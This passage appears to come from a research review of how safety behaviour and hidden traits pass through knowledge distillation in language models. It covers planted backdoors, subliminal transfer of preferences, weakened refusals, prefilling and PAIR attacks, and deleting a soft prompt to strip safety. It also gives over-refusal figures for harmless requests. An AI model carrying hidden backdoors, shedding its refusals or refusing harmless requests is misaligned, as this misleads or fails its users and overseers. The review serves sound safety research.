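Neither Shang and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues measured how often their models refuse harmless requests. The models' scores on mathematics and general knowledge show that they don't refuse everything, but they could still refuse harmless questions about medicines or kitchen knives.

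### A model as its own teacher

A developer without a safer teacher can make one by giving a copy of the student extra instructions. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, call their version OPSA. The teacher is a frozen copy of the student that receives instructions the student doesn't see, to be cautious with harmful requests and helpful with harmless ones. The student writes the replies and learns to match the teacher's probabilities, using a loss that weights forward and reverse KL equally. After training, the student should behave as if it had read the instructions.

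The student can learn only what the hidden text brings out in the teacher. Fu and colleagues therefore tested 30 texts on harmful requests and measured how often each turned an unsafe reply into a safe one. In three models, they then trained students using three texts, with success rates that ranged from 9% to 78% across the models. The texts that worked better on the teacher always produced safer students.

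They compared OPSA with two kinds of output-only training that used prompts from the same source. In one, the students learned from safe replies by a much larger DeepSeek model. In the other, they learned from their own refusals, written under a similar instruction, after a guard model had removed the unsafe ones. The harmful column averages three benchmarks, and the harmless column averages two.

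| Student | Harmful, before | Harmful, larger model's text | Harmful, own text | Harmful, OPSA | Harmless refused, own text | Harmless refused, OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 65.9% | 46.7% | 19.0% | 15.4% | 14.8% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 49.2% | 40.5% | 13.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.3% | 34.0% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 73.3% | 51.1% | 42.0% | 32.3% | 13.9% | 6.3% |
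| R1-Distill 8B | 54.8% | 34.4% | 10.0% | 8.8% | 8.0% | 4.1% |

The last two students are DeepSeek's distilled models, which gave harmful replies to more than half of the requests before this training. Text from the larger model helped least in every case and made the largest Qwen model less safe, much as o1-mini's replies had done in Zhang's experiment. The students' own refusals worked far better, although they too were plain text without probabilities. A stronger teacher may be unnecessary for refusals that the student can already produce with some prompting.

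OPSA made four of the five models safer than training on the students' own refusals did, and in three of these it also reduced refusals of harmless requests. With the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, part of the extra safety came from refusing more in general. OPSA also preserved reasoning better. The average score on mathematics, science and programming tests was 68.3 before training, 67.9 after OPSA and 64.8 after training on the students' own refusals. OPSA trains on full distributions and the other method on outputs alone, but the two also use different text. The students wrote the refusals before training, under an instruction, while with OPSA they wrote new replies throughout training without one.

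Measurements on the smallest Qwen model help explain the result. On 500 harmful requests, the predictions of the copy with the hidden text differed from the student's mainly in the first ten tokens of the reply, and hardly at all after the thirtieth. The largest differences were at words such as "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly". Where the predictions already match, the gradient is close to zero, so OPSA changes the beginning of a harmful reply and leaves most other text alone. Training on a written refusal puts the same weight on every token, including the many that have nothing to do with whether the model refuses.

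If OPSA teaches a student to recover from its own bad openings, it should help most against prefilling, an attack in which the attacker writes the first words of a compliant reply and the model has to continue. The results fit this prediction. Prefilling succeeded against the smaller R1-Distill model 14.3% of the time after training on its own refusals and 3.6% of the time after OPSA. It never succeeded against two of the Qwen models after OPSA. Against PAIR, in which an attacking model keeps rewriting the request based on the replies, OPSA did worse than text training in three of the five models.

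Related methods differ mainly in where they apply the loss. *SafeSteer* (2026) restricts it to tokens that a safety teacher uses much more often in refusals than the original model does. *PolicyAlign* (2026) uses a teacher given a written safety policy. It prefers reverse KL because this suppresses unacceptable replies, which is sensible for a student that already refuses fairly often.

Using a copy of the student as the teacher may have another advantage. Zhao and colleagues found that on-policy training on code and mathematics stalled early with larger teachers, ultimately reducing the loss by 25% on average, compared with 96% for teachers made by training the student further. They do not know why the learning signal fades, and their teachers had new weights instead of a hidden text, so the finding may not carry over to refusals.

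### Distilling a filter into a soft prompt

Many companies place a guard model behind their main model to check each reply and replace unsafe ones with a standard refusal. This works well on a server but roughly doubles the memory needed, which is a serious problem on a phone. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues, 2026) treats the main model and its guard together as the teacher. The student can therefore learn the guard's refusals, which are missing from both the main model's own text and its probabilities.

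The student is the main model with 100 learned vectors, called a soft prompt, in front of every user prompt. Training adjusts only these vectors. For each training prompt, the main model writes a reply y and the guard estimates the probability s that it is safe. Training then maximises

s · min(0, ln[q(y)/s]) + (1 − s) · min(0, ln[q(r)/(1 − s)])

where r is the standard refusal and q gives the student's probability for a whole reply. If the guard is 95% sure that a reply is unsafe, training raises the probability of the refusal until it reaches 95% and then stops. If the guard approves, training keeps the original reply likely. The teacher's token probabilities do not appear in the formula, so this is output-only distillation, with the guard's confidence as a weight.

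The formula comes from the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If this distance between student and teacher is 0.01, the average of any score between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 0.02. The guarantee applies to the average over the prompts on which the developer measures the distance, so the student can still fail on rare prompts.

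The Qualcomm researchers trained on 10,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and tested on HarmBench. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model gave safe replies 71% of the time on its own and 99% with its guard, which more than doubled the computation per token. With Gemma 2B and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the soft prompt raised the share of safe replies by 20% and added less than 10% to computation and less than 1% to memory use. LoRA matrices with the same number of adjustable values were consistently less effective. Adding a single learned direction to the model's activations barely helped the smaller Llama and made the larger one less safe.

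On a phone, the soft prompt lowered the 3-billion-parameter Llama's score on GSM8K mathematics problems from 52.5% to 48.5%, and its score for following individual instructions from 68.9% to 65.4%. A version trained with KL divergence was about as safe and followed instructions slightly better, but solved only 45.1% of the GSM8K problems. The losses in mathematics and instruction following are in the same range as those in Zhang's experiment, even though the model's weights never changed.

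The safety figures may somewhat overstate how safe the model is. A small Llama Guard model provided the training signal and a larger one judged the results, so the judge may miss some of the same errors that the student learned from the smaller model. The tests also do not measure how many harmless requests the soft prompt makes the model refuse. Because the refusals depend on 100 vectors outside the model's weights, anyone with access to the files can delete those vectors and restore the original model.

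## Memorised passages and hidden traits

The refusals that Mansurov and colleagues planted in their teachers passed to students mainly through the teachers' probabilities. The same may not be true of other hidden traits. A teacher may also recite parts of its training data, have preferences that its text never mentions, make characteristic mistakes, or keep abilities that it no longer shows. In the only direct comparison for recited passages, students picked up more of them from the teacher's text than from its full probabilities.

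### Passages only the teacher had memorised

Language models memorise some of their training data word for word, which is a problem when the data include private or copyrighted text. Like a planted refusal, a memorised passage is rare by prompt, meaning that the model recites it almost every time it is given its opening words and almost never on other prompts.

Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, fine-tuned an open 12-billion-parameter Pythia model as the teacher, using one million web texts of 256 tokens each. They then trained three 1.4-billion-parameter models. The first learned from the original texts without a teacher, and the second learned to match the teacher's probabilities on those texts. The third trained on text that the teacher generated by greedy decoding from the first 50 tokens of each original. They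 counted a text as memorised if a model given its first 50 tokens reproduced the next 50 exactly.

| Model | Texts memorised | Memorised by the teacher but not by the small model without one |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 12B | 0.33% | 1,955 |
| 1.4B, no teacher | 0.17% | – |
| 1.4B, teacher's probabilities | 0.07% | 18 |
| 1.4B, teacher's greedy text | 0.07% | 50 |

The two students memorised text at the same overall rate, which was less than half that of the model without a teacher. At least 90% of what each student memorised was text that the teacher and the model without a teacher had also memorised. These texts compress unusually well, so a small model can learn them easily from any source. The two methods differed only on the harder passages, where the student trained on text memorised nearly three times as many as the other student.

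The counts are small, and even the student trained on text learned fewer than 3% of the passages that only the teacher knew. If the counts varied like random draws, a gap of 32 would be about four standard deviations, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the comparison covers one pair of models and one dataset, and how much a student learns from probabilities varies widely between model families. Passages known only to the teacher made up about 2.5% of what the Pythia student memorised from probabilities, 13% for an OLMo-2 student and 27% (roughly 700 passages) for a Qwen3 student. Borkar and colleagues did not train OLMo-2 or Qwen3 students on greedy text.

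### Why the text carried more

When the teacher has memorised a text, its greedy continuation is that text, so the transfer set contains the passage word for word, and the one-hot target at every position trains the student to predict the exact next token. If the teacher has not memorised the text, it writes something else and the student never sees the original continuation, which is why the student trained on greedy text memorised so little overall.

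The student trained on probabilities receives the original passage as input, but it is trained to match the teacher's distribution at each position. A small student that cannot match the teacher's certainty can lower its loss by spreading probability over several plausible tokens. This usually prevents it from reciting the passage, because the correct token must be the student's most probable one 50 times in a row.

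Borkar and colleagues found signs of this in 696 texts that the teacher and the small model trained without a teacher had memorised, but the student trained on probabilities had not. The teacher was confident about these texts. The model trained without a teacher gave the actual words a high probability although its distributions were otherwise quite uncertain, which the researchers call forced memorisation. The student was just as uncertain and gave the actual words a low probability. The researchers did not repeat the analysis for the student trained on greedy text, but it learned from one-hot targets, as the model trained without a teacher did.

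Two design choices favoured training on the text. The researchers matched probabilities at a temperature of 2 and found that higher temperatures reduce memorisation, so a student trained at a temperature of 1 might have memorised more than 18 passages. They also started the greedy text from the teacher's own training passages, so the transfer set contained the opening words of every passage the teacher could recite. A developer who collects answers to ordinary questions would rarely get a recitation. Sampling would also introduce errors into many passages. If the teacher gives each correct token a probability of 98%, greedy decoding always recites the passage, but a sampled continuation gets 50 tokens in a row right only about 36% of the time.

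According to Borkar and colleagues, Verna Dankers and Vikas Raunak found in 2025 that machine translation students trained on a teacher's sentences typically inherit its memorisation. Developers of translation models usually have the teacher translate the sentences it was trained on, so the transfer set again includes the prompts that can elicit memorised text.

Developers can remove much of the risk before distillation. A simple classifier used the teacher's confidence in a text and the text's compressibility to identify every text that a student trained on probabilities would memorise. The student memorised a quarter of the texts in the test. At the rate memorisation naturally occurs, a classifier with the same accuracy would wrongly flag about 2,000 texts in a million, few enough for a developer to delete. The researchers also removed the 706 texts that the student had memorised, then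 distilled again. The new student memorised only four.

### Recovering data the student never saw

Full probabilities can also reveal memorised data that is missing from the transfer set. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained small networks on points with random labels, which could only be learned by memorising them. They then trained students on 60% of the points and tested them on the other 40%. With three possible labels, a student trained on the labels alone got about 30% right, no better than guessing, while a student trained on the teacher's probabilities got about 50%.

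In another experiment, a one-layer language model served as the teacher. It had memorised sums in modular arithmetic (where numbers wrap around at 113, like hours on a clock) without learning the rule. Students trained on enough of these sums at a temperature of 10 correctly answered all the other sums the teacher had memorised. On sums the teacher had not memorised, they did no better than the teacher. At a temperature of 0.1, which makes the targets almost one-hot, the students' results no longer depended on the teacher.

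In the simplest case, the teacher is a linear classifier that computes its logit as z = w·x, where x is the input and w is a list of d weights. Each logit gives the student one equation for the weights, so d independent examples determine all of them. The student can then compute the teacher's answer for any input, including points that the teacher memorised and the student never saw. The chosen class reveals only whether z is positive or negative, which leaves many possible values of w.

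This kind of recovery requires a student with enough capacity to represent the teacher's function, and enough examples to identify it. Behrens and Zdeborová gave their students the same capacity as the teacher. Borkar's student had about a ninth of its teacher's parameters, and a million texts cannot determine the teacher's 12 billion weights. These differences probably explain why temperature had opposite effects in the two studies. A high temperature brings out details that help a student of equal size reconstruct the teacher, but for a much smaller student it mainly weakens the training signal towards the exact passage.

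### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main experiment. A teacher model instructed to love owls writes number sequences, and a filter removes anything that refers to owls. A student model fine-tuned on the numbers then names the owl as its favourite animal more often. Cloud's team found the effect when teacher and student shared a base model, but not when, for example, GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model.

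They also offered a theoretical explanation. According to Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, the theory states that under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights in a direction aligned with the teacher. A simplified version takes only a few lines. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. On an input x, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about J(x)Δ, where J(x) contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by

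δ = η J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ

and therefore

δ · Δ = η |J(x)Δ|² ≥ 0

The step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever x is about. If the student's starting weights differ from the teacher's, its derivatives also differ, and the product can be positive or negative.

The argument uses the teacher's complete outputs, so it applies most directly to full-distribution distillation. Sampled tokens give the same training update on average, but with added noise. Hidden traits should therefore pass through both signals, though transferring them should take more data when the student trains only on text.

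### Hidden traits by text and by probabilities

Dubiński and colleagues found that a backdoor that made the model answer in French passed to the student through both text and token probabilities, but text took 50 times as many examples. They also tested whether a student could pick up a skill it did not have. They created a tiny neural network with 420 random parameters that turns four numbers into four others, and trained a Qwen3.6 teacher on 50,000 examples until it could predict the outputs. The teacher then wrote 250,000 lists of words and 10,000 answers to ordinary instructions. The researchers removed digits and words related to the task from both the text and the stored probabilities. The scores below show how much of the variation in the tiny network's outputs each model could predict.

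| Model | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.92 |
| Student trained on the teacher's top 32 probabilities | 0.38 |
| Best linear formula | 0.27 |
| Student trained on the teacher's sampled text | 0.00 |

The student trained on text learned the simple part of the trait, replying with four whole numbers every time, but did not learn the function. The original model replied with four whole numbers on only 0.1% of prompts. Training on text also worked when the student already had some of the skill. After training on answers from a teacher that was good at counting letters, a student's accuracy at the task rose from 27% to 44%, and to 60% in a variant that trained only the models' attention layers. The researchers did not train a letter-counting student on probabilities.

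Sampled text may also have transferred less of the French backdoor than the total amount of data suggests. The student trained on sampled text began to answer in French only after about 3.4 million examples. The rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% and fell to 8.5% by the end of training.

Tang, Anand and Paulo compared output-only and full-distribution distillation in small base models, which have had no chat training. In the output-only version, students learned from numbers written by a teacher with a favourite animal. In the full-distribution version, students continued ordinary texts and learned to match the teacher's token probabilities. Students picked up the preference more consistently, and with less training, from the probabilities. *Distill to Detect* (2026), a study of hidden biases, first trained students on a fixed set of teacher outputs, then found that on-policy training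 with the teacher's probabilities needed much less data to instil the bias. In both studies, the teacher wrote the training text for the output-only method and the student wrote it for the probability method, so the probabilities may not explain all of the advantage.

In Tang's experiments, much of the information the probabilities carried about the trait was fairly easy to detect. The researchers had removed all mention of the teacher's favourite animal from the students' texts, but the teacher still gave animal words a higher probability at many positions. Words related to the favourite appeared among its ten most probable tokens more than a hundred times as often as in the original model. When Tang and colleagues trained students to match only the teacher's top ten tokens and removed 43 animal names from the loss, transmission fell sharply. Some remained when teacher and student were the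 same model, but almost none passed from a 160-million-parameter teacher to a 410-million-parameter student. A developer who filters the text but keeps the full probabilities may therefore leave clear signs of the trait in them.

### What carries a trait in text

Simon Schrodi and colleagues traced subliminal learning to "divergence tokens", positions at which teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that the trait still transfers when the student trains only on these positions, and that leaving them out weakens the transfer. The same paper measured how much more likely each token becomes when the teacher has the trait. In sequences from a teacher with a preference for owls, five tokens accounted for about two thirds of the total difference. In *Imprinting*, the experiment on attitudes to risk, leaving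 out such positions also weakened the transfer.

If a trait changes the teacher's top choice, greedy text can carry it very efficiently. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the temperature at which the teacher generated its numbers. A preference for cats passed best through greedy text, while a preference for eagles passed better at higher temperatures. They suggest that the teacher that prefers cats gives its unusual digits high probability, so greedy decoding always includes them. The teacher that prefers eagles may spread its probability over several digits, which greedy decoding hides.

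Blank and colleagues explain the transfer with a steering vector, a fixed direction that researchers add to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. They measured how the instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations. When they added this shift to a model without the instruction, the model produced numbers that passed on the preference. Removing the shift from a teacher with the instruction prevented nearly all of the transfer. Training on the numbers shifted the student's activations in a similar direction, and reversing this change removed more than half of the preference.

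This account also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, preferences did not transfer for those where steering had failed to produce one. The steering vector makes a model write about the animal and also changes its unrelated choices in ways specific to that model. A filter removes mentions of the animal but leaves the other changes, which would not affect a different model in the same way.

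But a single vector cannot explain everything that passes from teacher to student. Dubiński and colleagues optimised a steering vector directly on the tiny-network task, and it scored about the same as their student on ordinary test inputs (0.39 against 0.38). On inputs halfway between the whole numbers used in training, the vector's score fell to 0.11, while the student's fell only to 0.29.

In some small models, number frequencies alone can pass on part of a teacher's preference. Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher began its replies with each number, then built new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These sequences passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. In earlier experiments on larger chat models, shuffling the teacher's numbers between replies removed most of the effect, so the order of the numbers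 or their relation to the prompt seems to matter more in those models.

### How much the starting model matters

The effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of small LoRA matrices, and that it depended on the instructions at the start of the prompt. One student, trained with Qwen's default instructions on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favourite animals. When the researchers removed those instructions from the test, the rate fell to 13%, close to the original 9%. Training all the weights also failed to produce the effect in experiments by Blank and colleagues, but it worked in one of Tang's Pythia models.

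Tang and colleagues also showed that the teacher and student need not start from the same weights. They trained many students with different settings and counted how many had a stronger preference than every student in a control group.

| Teacher and student | Students above all controls | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
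| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

These results are for training on text. The increases between different models are small, and the largest ones among Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. When the student was trained on probabilities, the starting model mattered much less. The preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and pairs of identical models had no consistent advantage. This makes sense if the student learns largely from the probabilities of animal names, since those words have the same meaning in both models.

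### Weakened refusals as a hidden trait

Weakened refusals can pass from teacher to student in the same way. Konig and colleagues weakened refusals in their teacher models by subtracting a vector from the models' activations, and the students became less safe after training on the teachers' greedy answers to harmless questions. Blank's team describes a similar process, but with a favourite animal instead of a refusal direction.

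To summarise the effect, Konig and colleagues divide the student's extra compliance with harmful requests, compared with a student of the normal teacher, by the teacher's own extra compliance. For Qwen2.5, this ratio rose steadily from 0.32 when the teacher complied with 23% of harmful requests to 0.61 when it complied with 92%. For Llama 2, it was only 0.07 when the teacher complied with 45%, then jumped to 0.25 at 94%.

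The researchers attribute the jump to stronger safety training in Llama 2. Greedy decoding could also contribute, because a small shift in the teacher's probabilities may leave nearly all of its top choices on harmless questions unchanged. A student trained on the probabilities could then pick up some of the shift before it appears in the teacher's text, but the researchers trained no such students. They also used LoRA, so a developer who trains all of the student's weights may see a smaller effect.

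### The teacher's mistakes

A student that imitates its teacher more closely will also imitate its errors. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) measured how often students agree with a teacher when it is right and when it is wrong. They compared these rates with those of control models, including one trained separately from the same starting weights and one whose "teacher" gave every answer the same probability.

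A small language model that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays showed one of the larger effects. When the teacher's probabilities made up 90% of the loss, the student's agreement with the teacher rose by up to 10 percentage points on the teacher's errors, but by just over 2 on correct predictions. The student was still slightly more accurate than the separately trained model, at 58.1% against 57.4%. A narrower student learned less from the teacher, but its agreement also rose more on errors than on correct predictions.

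Part of this asymmetry may arise because two models trained on the same text already agree on most correct predictions, but less often on errors. Suppose a control model agrees with 90% of the teacher's correct predictions and 55% of its errors. A student that closes a quarter of each gap to full agreement gains 2.5 points on correct predictions and about 11 on errors, which is close to the measured result. The asymmetry can therefore appear even if the student doesn't copy errors preferentially. The consequence for safety is the same either way, because the student has the most left to copy from the teacher's errors.

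When an image classifier used as a teacher fitted its training data almost perfectly, its probabilities gave students little information beyond the correct labels, and the students learned very little from it. Training the teacher on altered images left it less certain about its training data, and the students' agreement with its errors then rose by about 12 points instead of 0.2.

Mason-Williams and colleagues did not compare distillation from probabilities with distillation from chosen outputs in these experiments. A teacher's chosen outputs also contain its errors, but as one-hot targets they omit the teacher's uncertainty. Output-only distillation could therefore pass on both confident and unconfident errors, unless the developer filters the text for correctness.

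### Abilities missing from the teacher's outputs

A teacher can also have abilities that neither its text nor its probabilities show. Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, a process called unlearning. Most methods only suppress the knowledge, and brief fine-tuning brings it back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a student distilled from such a model also acquires the suppressed knowledge.

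The researchers used models of 100 million parameters. In one experiment the unwanted ability was Korean and the wanted one was English. In a parallel experiment they were multiplication and division, and addition and subtraction. After suppressing the unwanted ability in a model, the researchers trained a student with random starting weights to match that model's probabilities, using forward KL. The student learned the wanted ability. When fine-tuned on the unwanted one, it learned much more slowly than the model it was trained to match, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen such data.

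The result depended on the student's starting weights. In another test, two students matched almost perfectly the probabilities of a teacher that had never learned the unwanted ability. One student started from random weights, and the other started from a model that had the ability. When fine-tuned on the unwanted data, the student with random starting weights learned the ability as slowly as the teacher did, while the other quickly regained it. Two models can therefore give nearly identical probabilities on the tested data and still differ in what they can do after a little further training.

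These results are compatible with Dubiński's experiment, in which a skill passed from teacher to student through unrelated word lists. That teacher showed the skill whenever asked, and its student came from the same base model. In Lee's experiments, the teacher's probabilities on Korean text no longer showed the ability, and the student shared no earlier weights with the teacher.

Training from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. The student starts with the weights

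θ′ = (1 − a)θ + a b N

where θ stands for the suppressed model's weights, N for random weights, a for the amount of damage and b for the strength of the noise. More damage makes the unwanted ability harder to restore but takes longer to repair. At its strongest setting, the method made the ability as hard to restore as in a model trained from scratch on filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation. The researchers had to label only 0.01% of the pre-training data.

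A teacher that refuses to explain how to build a weapon may still know how. A student that starts from random weights and sees only the refusals would not learn the instructions. But most developers start from a pre-trained student, which may have already learned them from its own data. If so, training it to match the teacher's refusals suppresses that knowledge without removing it, and later fine-tuning can bring it back.
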